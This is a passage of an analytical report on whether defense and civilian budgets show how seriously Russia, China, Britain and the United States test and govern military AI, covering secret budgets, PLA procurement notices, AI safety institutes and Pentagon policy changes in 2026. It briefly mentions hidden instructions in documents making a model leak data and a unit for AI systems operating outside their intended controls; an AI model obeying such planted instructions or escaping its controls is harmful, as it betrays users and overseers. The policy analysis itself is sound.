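| Part of the "National defence" chapter, 2026 | Billions of rubles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, published | 2,627 | 22 percent |
| Applied defense research, published | 26 | 0.2 percent |
| Other published lines | 281 | 2 percent |
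| Secret | 9,187 | 76 percent |

Most of Russia's spending on weapons research must be in the secret part of the budget, because the published research line shows almost none even though the country is in the fifth year of a major war. Cooper also describes a secret program of basic research for defense and security. He guesses that it costs 40 billion to 60 billion rubles a year or more, because the open programs beside it average about 40 billion. Russia is also preparing an armament program for 2027 to 2036, and Cooper considers it extremely unlikely that the government will publish the cost before the war ends.

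Russia's budget has become more secret during the war. In 2023 secret lines made up 22.6 percent of all federal spending, then the highest share since at least 2005, according to the newspaper Kommersant's *Доля закрытых расходов бюджета стала рекордной с 2005 года* (2024). The original budget law for 2025 raised the share to about 29 percent. In the first quarter of 2026 it reached 38.2 percent, according to Kluge's *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* (2026), which estimates that about 85 percent of secret spending goes to the military. The first-quarter share may not be typical of the full year.

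Even the complete budget would leave out some of the army's equipment. Volunteers and soldiers' families have often donated motorcycles, buggies and other light vehicles. Cooper cites a Russian news report that citizens had given over 22 billion rubles for the military's needs, nearly as much as the published 2026 budget line for applied defense research.

### Cheap drones and digital war

It is unclear how much Russia spends on AI weapons or how it tests them. Cooper documents a change in what Russia buys. The army has put large numbers of cheap drones into service, many of them imported from China or assembled from Chinese parts, and relies less on tanks, which drones destroy easily. Many of the drones are first-person-view models, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera, so counting drones doesn't show how many of Russia's weapons use AI.

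Some prominent Russians want the army to use more AI. Yuri Baluevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the defense analyst Ruslan Pukhov argue that an era of "digital war" has begun, in which a state needs its own strong computing power. They concede that Russia lags in this. This is the view of one part of the Russian military establishment, and the government has not published a plan to pay for what they want.

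An army that launches drones every day in a war soon learns whether they find armored vehicles through jamming, without needing a test range or a budget line. It learns much less about mistakes that don't affect the fighting. If a drone's software identifies a farmer's van as an army truck, the operator may never find out, and nobody on the Russian side may have a reason to record it. Russia could therefore know a lot about how well its drones perform but little about how safe they are.

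Belousov has also been trying to make the ministry more efficient. Cooper reports that it is training officials in "lean management", which is meant to eliminate duplicated work and minimize documentation. Hegseth also cited duplication when he cut the Pentagon's testing office, but the published Russian examples concern form-filling and office procedures, so they are only weak evidence that weapons might get less testing.

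### Reading China's procurement notices

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes records of many of its smaller purchases. A unit issues a request for proposals, which describes what it wants and invites companies to bid, and later an award notice, which names the winner. CSET has used these documents in three large studies.

The earliest study was *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy. They picked out 343 contracts for AI equipment from tens of thousands of records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven kinds of application and checked the sorting with an AI tool, according to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*. They concluded that the PLA seemed to be spending about as much on AI as the US military, as The Record's *China’s PLA has made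 ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* reported.

That comparison is rough, because figures for American military AI spending in fiscal 2020 range from $0.9 billion to $4.1 billion. The Chinese side is just as uncertain. According to CSET, the PLA "prefers to keep a close hold over its actual, technical capabilities", so its most advanced projects are probably missing from public records.

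The two newer studies cover 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, uses 2,857 award notices for AI-related work. The notices named 1,560 winners, 338 of which won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. The CSET study sorts the winners into state-owned companies, research institutions and nontraditional vendors. Eleven of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, but nearly three quarters of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors.

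In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 of the requests that related to AI. They translated these with the model, then read a large part of them by hand. The paper concentrates on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and largely leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later.

| Study | Sample | How the researchers sorted it | Main limits |
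|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) | 343 contracts from 2020 | Seven kinds of application, by hand with an AI check | One year; public records only |
| *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) | 2,857 award notices, 2023–2024 | Three kinds of supplier | Covers who won, and public awards only |
| *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) | Over 9,000 requests, 2023–2024 | By military purpose, without counts | No secret documents or major weapons; the outcome of each request is unknown |

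The 9,000 requests cover more than AI weapons, because Probasco and colleagues used a broad definition that includes data collection and any hardware that may run AI. A request for cameras or data storage could qualify. They did not count requests by task, because some notices were too vague and others covered several tasks. Most of the requests had fairly small budgets. A PLA unit that requested a targeting algorithm may also never have received one that worked.

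Other researchers would struggle to check the results. The requests are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, though it invites readers to ask about sources.

### What the PLA asks of its software

The PLA evidently sets measurable reliability standards for some systems and buys some of the tools to check them. Some of its notices request face-recognition cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and up to 97 percent accuracy for faces seen from the side. A request for software to detect faked videos includes three benchmark datasets and four detection models. Another is for ways to test whether encryption would withstand a quantum computer.

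A strict-looking standard can still allow many errors. Another request asks for a system that can store at least five million faces. Suppose that a camera makes one false match in every 10 million comparisons and checks each visitor against all five million faces. The expected number of false matches per visitor is

5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.5,

so about four searches in ten would produce at least one false match. The two numbers come from different requests, and the PLA may mean something else by an erroneous capture. The example shows why an outsider needs to know how the army will use a system as well as its required accuracy.

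Most of these requirements also improve performance. The PLA wants software that helps missiles tell targets from background clutter. This could spare a civilian building, but it would also help the missiles sink more ships, so even an army that cared little about safety would buy it.

Many of the requests give companies only three to six months to deliver, which leaves little time for realistic trials. But Probasco and colleagues think that many of these purchases are prototypes, which an army can reasonably buy quickly. The deadlines would be more worrying if the PLA sent the products straight to combat units. The researchers have no information on how well the systems did in tests or in operation.

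Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants software that advises commanders partly because it doubts its own officers' ability to make decisions. An army that buys software for that reason may be reluctant to let the same officers overrule it. One request is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The published description doesn't mention weapons, but if the aircraft carried them, a small crew could hardly examine every target.

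The PLA also buys AI that it did not commission. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that three years of procurement documents show the PLA adopting commercial language models. A procurement notice, like a Pentagon budget line, would not show how much testing the companies had already done on their models.

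### Chinese military writing

Chinese officers and defense scholars also write about AI in journals. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* uses these articles to examine what might hold the PLA back. Lee's 2023 study *Overtaking on the Curve?* found that most Chinese analysts seemed to think the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI, though that judgment may be out of date. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* points to other possible weaknesses, such as a shortage of skilled staff and centralized decision-making, which could make it hard for the PLA to use AI advice well.

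Published doubts about AI are better evidence than official assurances, because an author writing in Chinese for other officers has little reason to impress foreigners. But an author who calls AI unreliable may be asking for more testing money, complaining that there is none, or summarizing foreign research. In each case, an outsider cannot tell what the PLA spends.

Comparing the articles with the notices can show whether the PLA is spending money on problems that its experts have identified. It seems to be doing so in cybersecurity, at least. Probasco and colleagues observe that Chinese scholars often write about how hard it is to keep networks secure, and they also found many requests for tools to defend networks. A researcher could make the same comparison for AI reliability by searching the 9,000 requests for the terms that Chinese authors use for testing and trustworthiness. The search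 would need to include both the everyday word for a test and *shiyan jianding*, the term for formal weapons trials.

This search is still needed even though CSET's report has no chapter on testing. The report is organized by military function, so requests for testing could be spread through every chapter.

### When silence is evidence

It is tempting to conclude that a state with no visible spending on AI safety does no safety work. How strong this inference is depends on how likely a careful state would be to publish such spending. Suppose that an outsider thinks a state is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful states publish a safety line with probability c and careless ones with probability k, then after finding no such line the outsider should put the probability that the state is careful at

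(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + (1 − k)).

The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Kind of budget | Careful states that publish a safety line | Careless states that do | Probability of care after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80 percent | 30 percent | 22 percent |
| Partly open | 30 percent | 10 percent | 44 percent |
| Closed | 5 percent | 2 percent | 49 percent |

An open budget that doesn't mention AI safety is a serious warning, but the same omission from a closed budget is very weak evidence. Russia keeps three quarters of the main defense chapter of its budget secret, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. China's budget belongs there too, although its procurement notices might belong in the middle row if somebody searched them thoroughly.

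Even the top row may overstate what can be learned. The Pentagon funds AI safety research without naming it in the title of any defense-wide budget line, so an analyst who treated a missing title as proof of neglect would have to conclude that the United States neglects safety too.

A state's silence is not evidence of care either, so outsiders have to rely on other evidence, such as its conduct in war, its positions in Geneva or, for China, its civilian research on AI safety. A military planner may still prepare for a careless opponent without believing that carelessness is likely, because wrongly trusting an opponent could do serious harm.

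A state's silence is more informative when it used to publish the information, because someone had to decide to stop. The Pentagon, for example, removed links to its test reports. The disappearance of the PLA's requests is harder to interpret, because they may have expired.

In more open countries, insiders and auditors supply some of the information missing from the budget, as they did after the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans* (Kluge, 2026) reports that Andrei Klepach lost his post as chief economist of Russia's state development bank after warning publicly about the mounting costs of the war. A Russian engineer who knew of a dangerous fault in a targeting system would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of complaints is also weak evidence of safety.

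### A promise that nobody can check

Russia's military spending in the first half of 2026 was 30 percent higher than a year earlier. In the first quarter, most of the increase came from secret budget lines, which grew by 43 percent. Yet Putin had said in June 2025 that Russia was "planning to reduce defence spending" over the next three years, and Cooper calculated that the 2026 budget would cut military spending by 13 percent after inflation.

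Russia still publishes enough about its total spending for outsiders to estimate the size of the secret part by subtraction, but this does not show what the secret part contains. If Russia announced that it would double its spending on testing autonomous weapons, outsiders could not check the promise this way, because the money would probably be in the secret part of the budget, along with spending on ammunition and missiles.

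Secrecy therefore hurts a careful state. The careful state in the earlier example benefited overall only because other governments saw its testing and trusted it. If it kept the testing secret, it would bear the net cost of $48 million and gain no trust. A careless state could claim to have a secret testing program without paying for one, so other governments would have to ignore such claims from either state. The careful state would then have less reason to pay for any testing that did not also improve its weapons.

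China and Russia have military reasons for secrecy, but they could share some useful information without giving away much. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States talk to China about the responsible use of AI that advises commanders. They think a binding agreement is unlikely but that continued talks could help set minimum technical standards.

The PLA has already published the error rates it wants from face-recognition cameras. It could also publish how often it allows its targeting software to mistake a civilian truck for a military one. Any government can publish a strict limit without meeting it, so foreign governments would learn much more if the PLA also let them watch some of the tests.

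## How much goes to AI safety research outside defense ministries?

Many armed forces keep their testing budgets secret or bury them in weapons programs, so an outsider might be tempted to use civilian safety budgets to judge how seriously a state takes AI safety in general, including in its armed forces. Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models and study how they fail, and some of these institutes have their own published budget line.

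This comparison covers only Britain and the United States. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and institutes in Canada, Japan and South Korea also do safety work with public money, and China has civilian research on AI safety. The comparison omits their budgets, which are not necessarily small, so the figures below cannot be used to rank states.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

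The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published a plan in October 2025 giving it £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million a year for the next four years (DSIT 2025). DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. It also warned that it might move funds between years and programs, so the figures may change.

This plan would have led an analyst to forecast a 9 percent cut followed by flat funding. A year later the government announced another £120 million for the institute, increasing the four-year plan by half, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already been involved in security incidents during testing, which put governments under pressure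 to act. Funding therefore rose in response to events and gave no early warning of them.

The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers. The institute's funding would rise to £90 million a year if the money were spread over the four years of the existing plan, or to £100 million a year in the last three years if it were spread over only those. Parliament approves departments' spending one year at a time, so the sums for later years are only planned.

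Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported that the whole package provided more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". The security items in that article add up to £479 million, but most of this would not go toward making AI safe. It would pay for things such as a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and better cyber security for hospitals and schools. Only two items, together less than a quarter of the package, clearly concern the safety of AI itself: the institute's £120 million, and £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

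In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect a focus on risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud. The institute therefore studies whether a criminal could use a commercial model to make a weapon, not whether the British army's weapons work safely. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest commercial models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

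The institute has one military connection, a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organization. AI Now, a research group that often criticizes AI companies, saw this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defense and national security. The partnership could also help the armed forces learn to test AI. DSIT's single yearly figure doesn't show how much of the institute's money goes to joint work with Dstl.

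### The American center

The US counterpart has a much smaller budget. Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, in the statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, "up to" $10 million of this was for expanding the work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could follow the instruction and give the center much less. House members who asked for more money for 2027 nevertheless described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

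The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" when he announced what the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" body, and the government has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it:

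- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of these is testing weapons, and most of them are not safety research either.

The center's $10 million appropriation stayed the same in 2026 and did not reflect the sharp changes in its conduct that year. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. It had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking about this in August. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the White House had recently asked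 the center to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics could influence the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

Some members of Congress want to spend far more. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, which summarizes a news report, puts the amount in a House discussion draft at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Even if that draft became law, Congress would have to appropriate the money.

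### Civilian and military sums side by side

The table converts pounds at the October 2026 rate of about $1.34.

| Funding | Period | Sum | Status | Dollars a year | Does the body work on military systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, existing plan | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £240 million | Planned in 2025 | $80 million | Mainly on commercial models, with a Dstl partnership |
| British institute, addition | Not stated | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 | $40 million if spread over four years | As above |
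| American center | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated | Up to $10 million | Not among its focus areas |
| All NIST research on AI, including the center | Fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriated | At least $55 million | NIST is a civilian agency |

The military figures in this comparison are less certain. The British ones are yearly averages from the 2026 investment plan, which allocates more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. The American one is the fiscal 2026 funding for the Pentagon's two main budget lines for developing autonomous systems.

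| Civilian money per year | Military money per year | Civilian dollars for each $100 of military money |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, existing plan, $80 million | Four named AI projects, $101 million | 80 |
| British institute, existing plan, $80 million | Autonomous systems, at least $1.7 billion | At most 5 |
| British institute with the addition over four years, $121 million | Autonomous systems, at least $1.7 billion | At most 7 |
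| American center, up to $10 million | Two autonomy lines, $1.2 billion | Less than 1 |
| All NIST research on AI, at least $55 million | Two autonomy lines, $1.2 billion | About 4.50 |

Relative to spending on autonomous weapons, Britain seems to spend several times as much on AI safety research as the United States if the American figure includes only the center. If it includes all of NIST's AI research, the two countries are about level. That broader figure probably overstates American spending on safety, because some of NIST's AI research concerns measurement in general.

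The Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare group is about 5,500 times the center's funding, but most of that request depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed.

### Why the ratio misleads

Safety research costs far less than weapons. The British institute's Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can pay for at least 25 projects. The £5 billion for autonomous systems would pay for 25,000 such projects, and there are probably not enough qualified researchers to do them. A state could therefore fund all the good safety research available for a few percent of what it spends on drones.

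Like the testing share of a drone purchase, the ratio falls whenever a state buys more weapons. If Britain doubled its spending on autonomous systems, the institute's planned budget would equal about 2.5 percent of that spending instead of about 5 percent, even though its scientists would be running the same tests.

Companies pay for a lot of safety work themselves, and government budgets don't include it. The US government relies heavily on this work. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but Burke found that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them. A small public budget may reflect a decision to leave the work to companies, which is a different failing from not caring whether anyone does it. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in free use of their models to Britain's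 new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is paying for it, but this supports biology and doesn't count as spending on AI safety.

Finally, the comparison omits safety research that armed forces fund themselves, such as DARPA's work on assuring autonomous systems. A state that funded this research through its defense ministry would look worse than one that funded it through a civilian institute, even if the research did more to make its weapons safe.

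### Do civilian budgets reveal priorities?

"Budgets are a statement of priorities," Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said when Congress agreed on the 2026 funding bill, which included a major increase for NIST. The argument has some force, because the Treasury could have spent the British institute's money elsewhere, and a government that worries about AI in one ministry may well worry about it in another.

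Carson's own example is poor. In NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), funding for laboratory programs falls from $857.2 million in 2025 to $843.9 million in 2026. NIST's headline increase came from $405.3 million that legislators directed to particular outside projects, so it had more to do with their local priorities than with AI.

Spending on other civilian AI research is a fairer comparison than spending on weapons, because both budgets then pay mainly for research. UKRI, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute's planned £240 million equals 15 percent of that, or about 22 percent with the new money. In the United States, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a pledge that,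 even if spread over ten years, would provide 50 times the center's funding each year. Britain evidently gives its civilian institute a much higher priority than the United States gives its center, even allowing for safety research that other American agencies fund.

A link between these civilian priorities and military practice is harder to find. In its 2027 budget, the administration asked Congress to cut the Pentagon's independent test office by two thirds and NIST by more than half. The proposed NIST cut is weak evidence of a shared attitude to safety, because it looks like part of a general reduction in science spending. The same budget would cut the National Science Foundation from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, published by the engineering society ASME.

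Britain provides better evidence against a link. In 2025, its civilian institute, one of the best-known AI testing bodies in the world, had £66 million for the year, while the Ministry of Defence was struggling to find enough qualified people to carry out its own AI policy. The institute and the ministry may even compete for the same scientists.

This evidence favors the view that civilian safety money tells outsiders little about military practice. Suppose that 60 percent of states with careful armed forces fund a civilian institute generously, and so do 50 percent of states with careless ones. These percentages are invented, but the British case suggests that the gap may be small. An outsider who starts with even odds and then learns that a state funds its institute well should raise the probability that its armed forces are careful only to

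0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

Commercial language models are a partial exception. AI Now pointed out that major AI companies were bringing their models into national security work and warned of the models' cyber vulnerabilities. If a civilian institute finds that hidden instructions in a document can make a model leak data, a headquarters that uses the same model to summarize intelligence reports probably has the same problem. Civilian tests can protect soldiers if the institute shares its results and the military acts on them. Such tests are much less useful for a drone whose manufacturer trained its own software to find tanks, because a civilian institute may never see that software.

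## Which safety decisions never appear in a budget?

A testing budget pays for people and equipment to find out when an AI weapon fails. Officials decide separately whether a program must be tested, whether it can go ahead despite bad results, and how much the weapon may do without a person's approval. In 2026 the US government changed several such rules by memo, at almost no cost.

### The January 2026 strategy

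On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page strategy calling for an "AI-first" military (Department of War, 2026). It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", one of which develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and strikes. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend.

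The 2027 budget request includes $500 million for the pace-setting projects, but the passages that bear most directly on safety do not appear in the budget.

The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" mentions neither testing nor the judgment and care that the Pentagon's 2020 principles require of staff. It calls for models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. Truthful answers matter for safety, and checking for them will cost money. Hegseth did not withdraw the 2020 principles, but he ordered the Pentagon's AI office to bring all AI guidance into line with the strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy also left the Pentagon's stated preference for human control in place, and warned that commanders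 could interpret that preference in different ways or ignore it.

Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppose a company sells a model on the condition that it never picks targets without a person's approval. US policy does not prohibit weapons that pick targets without approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the new language the company would have to drop its condition, though the price of the contract need not change. The remaining limits would be the law and the Pentagon's own directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

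A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can now waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point about some of them. If one office accepts another's security approval instead of repeating the checks, troops could get useful software months earlier and be no less safe.

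The board might also be able to waive a much more important rule, the requirement in Directive 3000.09 for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, because that requirement is only department policy. The strategy does not mention the directive, so the board's power over it is unclear. The board cannot waive DOT&E's evaluations of major programs, because a law requires them.

If ten officials sat on the board and met for two hours a month, they would spend a combined 240 hours a year on it, about an eighth of one full-time job, and no budget table would show that time. The strategy also does not require the board to publish its waivers.

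Two other instructions affect testing without changing its funding. The Pentagon wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, so a team that needs three months to check a model will usually finish after a newer one has replaced it. Project leaders must also report every month on how fast they deploy AI, but the strategy does not require them to report error or accident rates. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Choosing these measures required no spending, but it may affect later budgets.

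### The dispute with Anthropic

Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that a $200 million contract collapsed. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. President Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

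Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also claimed that the government was punishing the company for its views. Hegseth argued that a supplier's safety restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree partly about facts and partly about who should decide. Tests could show whether a model is reliable enough to pick targets, and good results would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, but no test could settle its objection to surveillance. The Pentagon's worry that a supplier might interfere during an operation is reasonable for any army, but a contract term that forbids a use is different from a model that stops working. The Pentagon could want freedom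 from a supplier's conditions without planning to use Claude in autonomous weapons, so its position is weak evidence about what it intends to deploy.

The courts have split on the designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one of them was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering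 asking the full court to review the decision.

If the Pentagon spent the same money on another company's model, no budget total would change, and if it left the money unspent, its safety share would rise. The ministry in the earlier example spent $60 million on safety and $1 billion on building AI. If it canceled a $200 million contract because the supplier insisted on safety limits, its safety share would rise from 6 percent to 7.5 percent (60 / 800).

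### The June memorandum and the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

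The memorandum also turns the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The policy could improve safety, because testers need to know when a supplier changes a model they have already checked, but it could also reduce safety by preventing a company that discovered a dangerous fault from switching its model off.

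By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

A new directive could relax the rules considerably by changing a definition. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the current examples of such groups are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The current wording leaves it unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks. If the Pentagon let "any armored vehicle in this valley" count as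 a specific target group, drones that now need the senior review could be exempt. The drones would cost the same, and the Pentagon would save a little on reviews.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" or limits human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the armed forces would want reliable weapons anyway. That is a better reason to expect tests of whether a drone hits tanks than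 tests of whether it avoids civilian vehicles such as tractors.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. If officials believe it does, the new version may be stricter than critics expect. If they don't, the statement is weak evidence of what the new version will require.

Parts of the memorandum do require money. It calls for a test range for national security uses of AI and for research on making AI reliable and controllable, both "subject to the availability of appropriations". If the 2028 budget request contains no money for the range, outsiders will have good evidence that the administration has given it a low priority. They won't be able to use the budget to check on the new rules for suppliers in this way.

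### Clauses in the 2027 defense bills

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization act, which includes detailed rules for autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill. The table groups the rules by what they would cost.

| Clause in the Senate committee's bill | What carrying it out would take | Would a budget line move? |
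|---|---|---|
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Orders and existing procedures | No |
| The senior review of autonomous weapons becomes law | The same officials, who already do it | No |
| Operators can supervise and stop the weapon, with a manual fail-safe | Engineering in each weapon | Yes, but inside each weapon's budget |
| Weapons keep records of how they selected targets | Data storage, and people to read the records | Slightly, inside weapon or maintenance budgets |
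| A repository collects failures and near misses | A database and a small staff | Perhaps, if it gets its own line |
| DOT&E ensures that the weapons work in realistic conditions | Testers and trials | Yes, in the office's account |

The House committee's bill gives the Pentagon more freedom, telling it to update its directive and take many of the same issues into account. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to put strong rules into the final act. Congress had not enacted any of these clauses by early December.

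Putting the senior review into law would cost nothing and would stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, because the board can waive only requirements that are not in law. Congress already requires a yearly report to the defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 authorization act adds legal reviews to that reporting requirement, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, and obliges the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. These rules require only a few staff reports a year and give legislators information that no budget contains, though the public may not see it.

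The Pentagon can also reorganize itself before Congress acts. On September 30, five months after the 2027 budget request, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. The command needs legislation, but according to a November 30 memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

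### Modes, rules of engagement and legal reviews

An army can change how much autonomy a weapon has without buying a new one. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can find, track and attack a target on their own. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The armed forces could remove that step by changing a procedure.

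A purchase record for the Turkish drone Kargu-2 would not show whether a human operator carries out its strikes. Its manufacturer, STM, says that one does. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, though STM disputes this conclusion.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, are hard to see in a budget. Suppose a commander requires drone operators to watch a vehicle for 30 seconds before approving a strike, and later cuts this to five seconds. Spending on drones, fuel and operators' pay stays the same. The army may fire more munitions and buy replacements, but an outsider could not tell whether the rule change or heavier fighting was the cause. Armed forces usually keep such rules secret because an enemy who knew them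 could exploit them.

Legal reviews cost very little. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but does not require them to publish the results. If a ministry employed ten full-time reviewers at $250,000 each, it would spend $2.5 million a year, about 0.001 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget for research, development and testing. The amount spent matters less than whether the lawyers see realistic test data and whether an unfavorable opinion can stop a program.

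### Rules without staff

Someone who trusts budgets could reply that unfunded rules are worthless, because a rule that requires testing does nothing unless somebody is paid to test. On this view, outsiders should look at spending on staff and ignore the written rules.

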